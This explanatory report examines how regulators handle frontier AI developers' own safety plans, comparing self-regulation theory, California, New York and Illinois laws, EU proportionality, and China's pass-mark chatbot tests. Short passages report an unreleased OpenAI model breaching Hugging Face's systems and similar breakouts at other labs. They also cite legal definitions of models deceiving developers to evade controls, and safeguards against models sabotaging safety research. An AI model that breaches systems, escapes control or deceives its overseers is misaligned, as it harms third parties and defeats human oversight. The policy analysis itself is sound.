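# Regulator-specified safety measures when a frontier AI developer's own safety plan is found inadequate

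## Who writes the safety measures, and what happens when they fall short

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that want to limit severe risks from these models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, have mostly let the companies choose their own safety measures. They ask each company to write a safety plan that explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and then hold the company to that plan with varying firmness. This approach leaves open what officials can do when the plan is too weak.

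A developer knows its model best, because it trained the model, ran the tests and employs many of the people who understand the results. But it gains from weak rules, since every safeguard costs it money and causes delay, while much of the harm from a missing safeguard would fall on other people. A regulator has every reason to want strong rules but knows far less about what they should contain. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that the harm could exceed anything a developer could pay in compensation, and that democratic governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society.

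*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. It points out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that models can spread quickly. It calls for a process to set safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. For enforcement, it suggests a supervisory authority that could identify and punish breaches, or a requirement to hold a license to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. A developer that is fined or refused a license does not learn from that alone which safety measures would have been adequate.

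### What a safety plan contains

Anthropic published the first safety plan in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the twelve plans. Three elements form their core. Nine plans set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. Eleven include security measures for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. All twelve include deployment safeguards, which limit what users can get out of a released model. Beyond this core, nine plans include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. This omission matters more than it may seem to, because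 a developer that tests poorly may never learn that its model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, is an example of a developer's own safety plan. One of its thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain automated filters on dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, testing that attacks its own safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and security against theft. It also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products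 or stealing their model weights. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its safety plan, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. In some circumstances, outside experts comment on the assessment, but they cannot veto it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the plan, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

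A developer can also rewrite its own plan. Earlier versions of Anthropic's plan committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3, in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, broadly defends the candor of the change, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. That may well be right as advice to a company, but it means that a regulator who relies on the plan is judging the company by a standard the company controls.

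OpenAI revised its plan under more pressure. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two main risk levels. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and said that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing plan. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the rewrite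 the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI found the gaps, chose the remedies and set its own conditions for resuming work. It may have done all of this well, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

### Three ways to divide the work

Laws on hazardous industries share out the writing of safety measures in roughly three ways, and many laws mix them.

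Under self-certification, the firm writes its own safety measures and declares that it follows them, with no prior approval. The best argument for it is that insiders know more and can inspect more thoroughly. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite reported evidence for this from the drug industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and usually stayed more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. But Braithwaite also identified the flaw, which is that firms more able to regulate themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so. American rules on oil spills at the time came close to pure self-certification. Oil companies had to write a spill-prevention plan and have an engineer certify it, and they faced penalties of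 $5,000 a day for departing from it. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred, so it could not catch a weak plan beforehand.

Under co-regulation, industry writes the detailed rules, and a public body can accept, refuse or replace them. The best argument for this approach is that judging a safeguard is easier than inventing one. Schuett and colleagues rely on that argument when they assume that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to set detailed rules.

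Under a prescriptive standard, the state sets the measure, test or number that firms must meet. Everyone knows what the law requires, officials can prove a breach without a dispute between experts, and no firm can negotiate a weaker version. Even Braithwaite, an advocate of rules written by firms, wanted the limit on coal dust in mines to be national and nonnegotiable, and thought that a mine unable to meet it should close. The usual complaint is that fixed rules become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Executives at leading drug companies told Braithwaite that official rules had sometimes forced them to adopt controls they considered second-best.

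A less obvious objection to one strict standard for all firms comes from a model by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, which Braithwaite summarizes. Let C(s) be a firm's cost of meeting a standard of strictness s, p the chance that inspectors catch a violation, and F what the firm loses if they do. A firm that cares only about money complies when C(s) < p × F. Tightening the standard raises C(s) steeply but barely changes p × F. The firms that still comply perform better, but others stop complying and risk being caught, and past some point overall protection falls. That point differs from firm to firm, so rules tailored to each can protect the public better than a single strict standard. The model supports tailoring, but it equally supports raising p and F. Tailoring should also be more manageable for frontier AI than for most industries, since only a handful of developers can be at the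 frontier at any time.

Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree. At one end is a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. At the other is a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. They recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more rules as knowledge grows. They also recommend having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. These recommendations assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are young, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

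Two of the assumptions are in tension, because it is unclear how regulators with little expertise and little access to information could judge whether a plan is adequate. Judging a plan is probably still easier than designing one, just as a bridge inspector need not be able to design a bridge, but the inspector has load tables and a century of bridge collapses to learn from. The recommendation to build expertise is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, because without that expertise, principles plus oversight would amount to developers certifying their own plans.

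Later work has mostly added evidence of what happens when governments build on plans that companies wrote. GovAI notes that voluntary plans became a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union. Developers then began to separate the voluntary document from the legal one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its main plan to specific legal duties, while the main plan continues to cover internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its plan. Separating the documents can be innocent, since statutes define terms in their own ways, but a developer that faces penalties for breaking its own promises also has a reason to promise less in the legal document.

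### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite's 1982 article proposed what he called enforced self-regulation, the classic attempt to use a firm's knowledge without leaving it free to go easy on itself. A revised version became a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), one of the best-known books on how regulators should behave.

1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
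2. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. The legislature sets minimum standards that no approved rules may undercut, and citizens' groups can comment on the draft.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules inside the firm, and government inspectors audit that group.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must report them to the agency, and commits a crime by staying silent.
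5. Breaking the approved rules is an offense, just as if the state had written them.

No industry had the whole scheme, but American coal mining had much of it. Mine operators submitted their own plans for holding up the roof, and the agency approved them against published criteria for common techniques. An operator could use an unusual design after convincing the agency's district manager that it would protect miners at least as well. Approved plans were enforceable. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to comply with a roof plan.

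Approving each company's rules might overwhelm officials with paperwork, though Braithwaite learned from the mine agency that most approvals took a couple of person-days, and innovative plans up to thirty. He also expected rules written for each company to be updated faster when a new danger appeared. Every company would have to rewrite its rules at once, and willing companies would be following better rules while the agency was still arguing with the rest. Under a general standard, all companies would wait for the final text.

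Braithwaite admitted that he had a weaker answer to another objection, that companies would write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law and their lawyers would spend longer on the drafts than any civil servant could. He could reply only that firms evade every kind of rule, and that short, specific rules are harder to evade than long, general ones. Approval can also become a formality. Braithwaite attributed the crash of an Air New Zealand flight in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, partly to officials' failure to scrutinize an unusual route. The mine agency could approve a roof in two days because it already knew what a sound roof looked like. Nearly every frontier AI plan is unusual, so the crash is the more troubling precedent.

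Under the 1982 model, the regulator can only send rules back to the company. Braithwaite listed several existing powers that went further. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the head of the EPA could order a manufacturer to revise quality-control procedures that he found inadequate. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies that misled consumers to adopt particular policies and monitor their own compliance. Courts in Sweden and in the Australian state of Victoria could impose special consumer-protection rules on a single company, and breaking those rules was a crime.

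### Four questions that run together

People arguing about whether a developer's safety plan is "enforceable" tend to conflate four questions: whether the developer followed the plan, whether the plan is adequate, who has to prove it, and who writes the replacement if the plan falls short. A law can settle any one of these without settling the others.

Checking whether a developer followed its plan means comparing its conduct with the text, and neither a pass nor a failure is strong evidence about safety. A US appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that departed from the specifications in its emissions certificate, although Chrysler argued that the emissions stayed within federal limits. By the same logic, a developer with an undemanding plan could pass every inspection while a rival with a demanding plan is penalized for a small lapse. Anthropic's yearly outside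 check also compares the company's conduct with its plan.

Regulators need a standard from outside a firm's safety plan to judge whether the plan is adequate, such as a statutory phrase, a minimum level of protection, or the practice of the best firms. An inadequacy finding is a regulator's formal conclusion that a firm's own measures do not meet the legal standard. If a law sets no such standard, officials have no basis for making that finding, however large the law's fines.

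When evidence is thin, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that a safeguard fails, the firm benefits from missing evidence. A duty to demonstrate compliance reverses this. British offshore oil operators, for example, must show that they have cut risk to "as low as reasonably practicable." The argument for putting the burden on firms is that insiders can find out things that outsiders cannot. Braithwaite describes a medical director who suspected a scientist of running ten safety trials of a drug and inventing the other ninety. The director could quietly count the animals taken from the store and measure how much of the drug was gone. A government inspector would have found this practically impossible, and an alarmed culprit could have poured the right amount of the drug down the sink. The drawback of the duty is that nobody can prove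 some things about new technology, and in those cases a strict version would amount to a ban.

Most schemes give little detail about what replaces an inadequate plan. A regulator may send the plan back for the firm to revise, which draws on the firm's expertise but also gives it a chance to stall. It may order a replacement measure, a specific safeguard that replaces or supplements the firm's own, as the European Commission can when it issues a specification decision telling a large technology company what it must do to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Or it may write a standard for the whole industry. The more precisely officials specify a measure, the more they need to know, and the more responsibility they bear if it fails or costs far more than it was worth.

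### How much a regulator may order

European law addresses the worry about excessive orders with a general proportionality test. The usual statement of the test comes from the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), which lawyers call Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the challenge. The EU's member governments, acting in the Council, had banned five hormones in livestock farming. The federation, drug manufacturers and others argued that the ban was disproportionate, and the Court addressed the argument in three steps.

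The Court asked whether the ban was suitable for its aim. The challengers said that nobody could enforce it, because all meat contains natural hormones that would hide the banned ones, and that the ban would create a dangerous black market. The Court replied that other methods of control existed, and that allowing some hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either.

The Court next considered necessity, which requires the authority to choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. The challengers proposed giving consumers information and advice. But the Council was also trying to protect health and to remove barriers to trade between countries with different hormone rules, and the Court accepted its view that information and labels could not achieve those aims.

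The last step is to weigh the burden against the aim. The traders stood to lose a lot of money, but the Court held that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses.

To see how the steps apply to a single order, suppose a mine inspector finds one tunnel badly supported. A painted warning line would be cheap but wouldn't hold up the roof, so it is unsuitable. If extra roof bolts would make the miners as safe as closing the tunnel would, she must order the bolts. If they would not, she may close the tunnel, provided that the loss is not out of proportion to the danger. Closing the whole mine would fail at the second step. The outcome depends on how well each measure works, and with an AI model, the developer objecting to the order has much of the evidence on that.

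The test is easier for authorities to meet than it sounds. Because the Council had wide political discretion over farming, the Court of Justice of the European Communities would strike the ban down only if it was "manifestly inappropriate." The Court also declined to investigate the claim that science had shown the hormones to be safe, because disagreement among national authorities about the danger was enough to let the Council act. That deference was for lawmakers, so a regulator that gives an order to one company cannot claim all of it, although EU courts also allow the Commission some discretion in complex technical judgments.

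United States law does not generally require an agency to choose the least burdensome measure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts check whether the agency stayed within its statute, considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision, and they set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Congress can add a least-burdensome requirement to a particular statute, as it did in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

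## How California, New York and Illinois enforce the plan a developer wrote

California, New York and Illinois, the three US states with frontier AI laws, avoid the problem of excessive orders by giving no official the power to order a safety measure. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. Nobody in government approves the plan first, so the laws come close to pure self-certification. The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls these laws a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states and everywhere else.

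### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Like the later laws, it left developers to write their own plans, but it added a regulator, compliance statements and a duty of care. Each developer would have sent a yearly certificate of compliance, made under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. In August 2024, legislators replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen thresholds and audit rules for the whole industry. They also replaced the sworn certificates with statements of compliance sent to the Attorney General.

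The duty of care would have made a plan's quality a legal matter. The final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance," which is harder to give. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in American negligence law, and courts apply it by asking what a careful company would have done, whatever the defendant had promised. A court applying the bill could have considered how good the plan was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similar models. Neither the division nor the board would have approved individual plans, so a judge would usually have assessed a plan after something had gone wrong.

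Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and costliest models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. Newsom's main objection applies equally to SB 53, which also covers developers by size, but SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's duty of care and compliance statements. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 itself lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

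### Who must write a plan, and what goes into it

SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer has to write a safety plan only if it is "large," meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. In all three states, the main penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

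The plan must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. national, international and industry standards
2. the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. safeguards against that risk
4. review of the safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
5. assessment by third parties
6. updates to the plan
7. security for unreleased model weights
8. response to safety incidents
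9. internal governance
10. risks from the developer's own use of its models

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

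With each new model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. About every three months, it sends a state office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
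| What the plan describes | How the developer "approaches" the ten topics | "In detail," how it "handles" the same topics | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
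| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The definition of an incident, which is nearly the same in all three laws, matters more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 met none of these descriptions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, as did similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta. The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

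### What counts as a violation

California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own plan. New York and Illinois penalize the same violations, and Illinois also penalizes failing to get an audit. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company that the plan requirement covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, though fines for several violations could add up.

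It can be hard to tell even whether a developer followed its own plan. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog read OpenAI's plan as requiring safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets." Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the plan but called its own wording "ambiguous." OpenAI had explained in the model's safety report that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy.

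Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer because the insurer wrote it, but SB 53 has no similar rule for developers' safety plans. A developer can leave a promise vague, choose the narrower reading when the promise becomes inconvenient, and argue that it acted in good faith. The dispute still shows some value in making plans public, because an outside group with no access to OpenAI's systems could compare a release with a promise and make a specific accusation to the Attorney General.

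### Whether any official may reject a plan

SB 53 does not let any official find a plan inadequate or order a change to it. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports and reviews incidents. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year. The Attorney General can sue over a missing or incomplete document. This tests whether the plan covers the ten topics, but the statute sets no level of safety for the plan to reach. The phrase "due care" appears in an opening statement of what the legislature hopes developers will do, but no duty or penalty depends on it. The statute also lists "adequacy" among the things the developer reviews for itself.

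New York comes slightly closer to letting a regulator specify safety measures. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to administer the law. The office can write rules to implement it and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their plans. The office could probably define what "in detail" requires. A rule that set minimum safeguards would be much harder to defend, because the statute gives the office no safety standard to implement. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

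The New York office also keeps a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. The requirement resembles a license, but the office has no stated power to turn away a developer because its safeguards are poor.

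Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to examine its conduct. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept payment that depends on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and must then publish the report with redactions.

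The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with the section of the law on safety plans and disclosure. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied," explains any material departures, assesses internal controls, and recommends better processes for ensuring compliance. A competent auditor will notice a weak plan and may well say so, but the developer does not have to act on the comment. Illinois has the inspection of internal controls found in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but not the step in which an agency sends back rules that are too lax.

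All three laws therefore require a developer to follow its plan, but leave open whether the plan is good enough and who would write a better one. The Attorney General also carries the burden of proof.

### What New York took out

In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed a stricter version of the law. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by crimes a model committed by itself. Before any deployment, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and describe reasonable protections in its plan. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The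 Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop.

Under that text, a court could have found a plan inadequate and stopped a release. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the whole article. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment as the law's final version. It removed the bar on deployment, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the Act's own provision for injunctions, and it cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the weakening to pressure from the technology industry. An earlier amendment had already removed a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

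The legislature also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The 2025 text included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. In exchange, the legislature created the new office and gave it rulemaking power. The office may prove useful, but it can't easily restore by rule what the legislature repealed.

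### A weak plan, followed exactly

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes a plan that covers all ten topics. Under the plan, a model counts as a biological weapons risk only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step without any other source. The developer will test for this with one multiple-choice exam, and models below the threshold get no special safeguards. The developer gives its new model the exam, reports the score accurately and releases the model. A month later, university biologists show that the model gives substantial help to people with some laboratory training, a group the plan does not cover.

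In California, the Attorney General would find that the developer's plan is complete, its report is honest and its conduct matches both. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. He could sue under SB 53 if the developer had misled the public about the risk, but a developer that openly describes a weak plan with a single exam has a good defense, because it has misled nobody.

New York's Attorney General could complain that the plan lacked detail, and the new office could demand a fuller account of the exam. The developer would then publish that account and keep using the exam. Under the 2025 text, the Attorney General could have argued that the safeguards were inappropriate and asked a judge to halt the deployment. She would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, relying mainly on the biologists' findings.

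In Illinois, the auditor would confirm in 2028 that the developer had given the exam as promised. If the audit became embarrassing, the developer could drop the exam from its plan, as long as it published the new version within 30 days along with a justification, which no official has to accept.

Officials also have powers outside these three laws. SB 53 leaves other law intact, and California's unfair competition statute, for example, lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served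 a subpoena in late September 2026. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks at the company.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If the court accepts the part about safeguards, it will have judged a frontier developer by a standard that the developer did not write. But a lawsuit is a slow way to correct a safety plan, and it deals with only one company at a time. This one also followed a break-in, whereas in the example of the biologists there would be no victim yet.

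### Whether the law should require adequate practices

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, regards this gap as the central failure of frontier AI law. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from mid-2026, argues that no enacted law requires a developer's practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is correct for the three states, though the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice require more. In a November 2025 memo, ARI pointed out that a company could satisfy SB 53 with a plan to do essentially nothing, and that the law would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a released model. A one-sentence plan would probably fail because it would not cover the ten topics, but a longer plan with equally little in it would pass.

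ARI's evidence is that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments over two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. The public record supports the pattern, but the cases differ in seriousness:

- OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its plan stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements, under stated conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
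- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later, having called the release experimental. The company had promised governments that it would report on its major models. This was a delay in disclosure, and it did not lower any safeguard.
- Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed it, so that the standard no longer covered some insiders with access to the model weights. In February 2026 it withdrew the commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever its competitors did.

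The last change reveals the most about these laws, because SB 53 was already in force and gave nobody grounds to object. The withdrawn promise may not have been part of the plan that California enforces, since Anthropic keeps separate documents for some legal duties. The changes show that a law which holds companies to their promises gives the public little protection if the companies can withdraw them, but the changes don't prove that the developers' models became more dangerous.

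Stronger enforcement of the same kind would not solve this. In the model by Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the state sets the strictness *s* of a standard that costs a firm C(s) to meet. Under the state laws, the firm chooses *s* itself and gains R(s) in reputation from a plan of that strictness. If enforcement is weak, the firm can promise a strict plan, gain R(s) and avoid paying C(s). If audits and fines make cheating unprofitable, a firm that cares only about money will choose the plan with the largest R(s) − C(s). It will be more likely to keep its promises, but they need not be stricter, because it considers harm to outsiders only as far as that harm affects its reputation.

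Defenders of the laws reply that nobody yet knows what an adequate plan contains. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards while producing evidence for later laws. The report does not see SB 53 as the final step, and it calls on California to improve independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

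This defense depends on the evidence becoming available, and so far the record is mixed. Published plans made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex possible, but the best-known AI safety incident of 2026 triggered no report under SB 53. Singer and colleagues also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 does not provide for inspections or audits. ARI more accurately describes enforcement as relying on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois will supply some of the missing verification starting in 2028. OpenAI, which fought SB 53, now wants California to strengthen it.

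Bailey's objection is also aimed at prescriptive rules, and SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act contained few of them. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but both bills relied mainly on a general standard of reasonableness. Courts have applied that standard to new technologies since the early railroads, usually before anyone had agreed on detailed safety rules. Developers would have designed most of their safeguards themselves and defended them in court if challenged. The better argument against that approach is that developers would not have known in advance what a court would accept, and the judges deciding the first cases would have had neither technical staff nor an established practice to compare the plan with.

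## China's state-written safety tests

China comes closest to a prescriptive standard for general-purpose AI. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must test the chatbot on questions chosen to provoke harmful answers, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern politics, discrimination and other people's rights, so the system offers better evidence about how fixed pass marks work than about how to control severe risks.

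### How a company registers a chatbot

Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 17 covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

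The rules leave most of the procedure unstated. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced it together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public product, it also submits a safety self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
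3. It gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that officials, or possibly contractors, can question the model before launch.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model with further training, and they test it again.

The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. An app that only calls a model already on file can use a lighter provincial procedure, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*.

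Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that lawyers thought many companies only had to register, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials could keep a product offline. Some bills in the US Congress would give regulators a similar power.

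One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail. It changes the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. Officials decide whether the model is good enough but leave the company to design the fix. The government publishes only successful filings, 190 by August 2024 and 663 by December 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The penalty for a weak model is delay, which can be expensive when rivals release new models every few months.

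### The numbers

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the technical standard for the assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology*, as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

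Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider writes three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and tests the model on random samples.

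| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most errors allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

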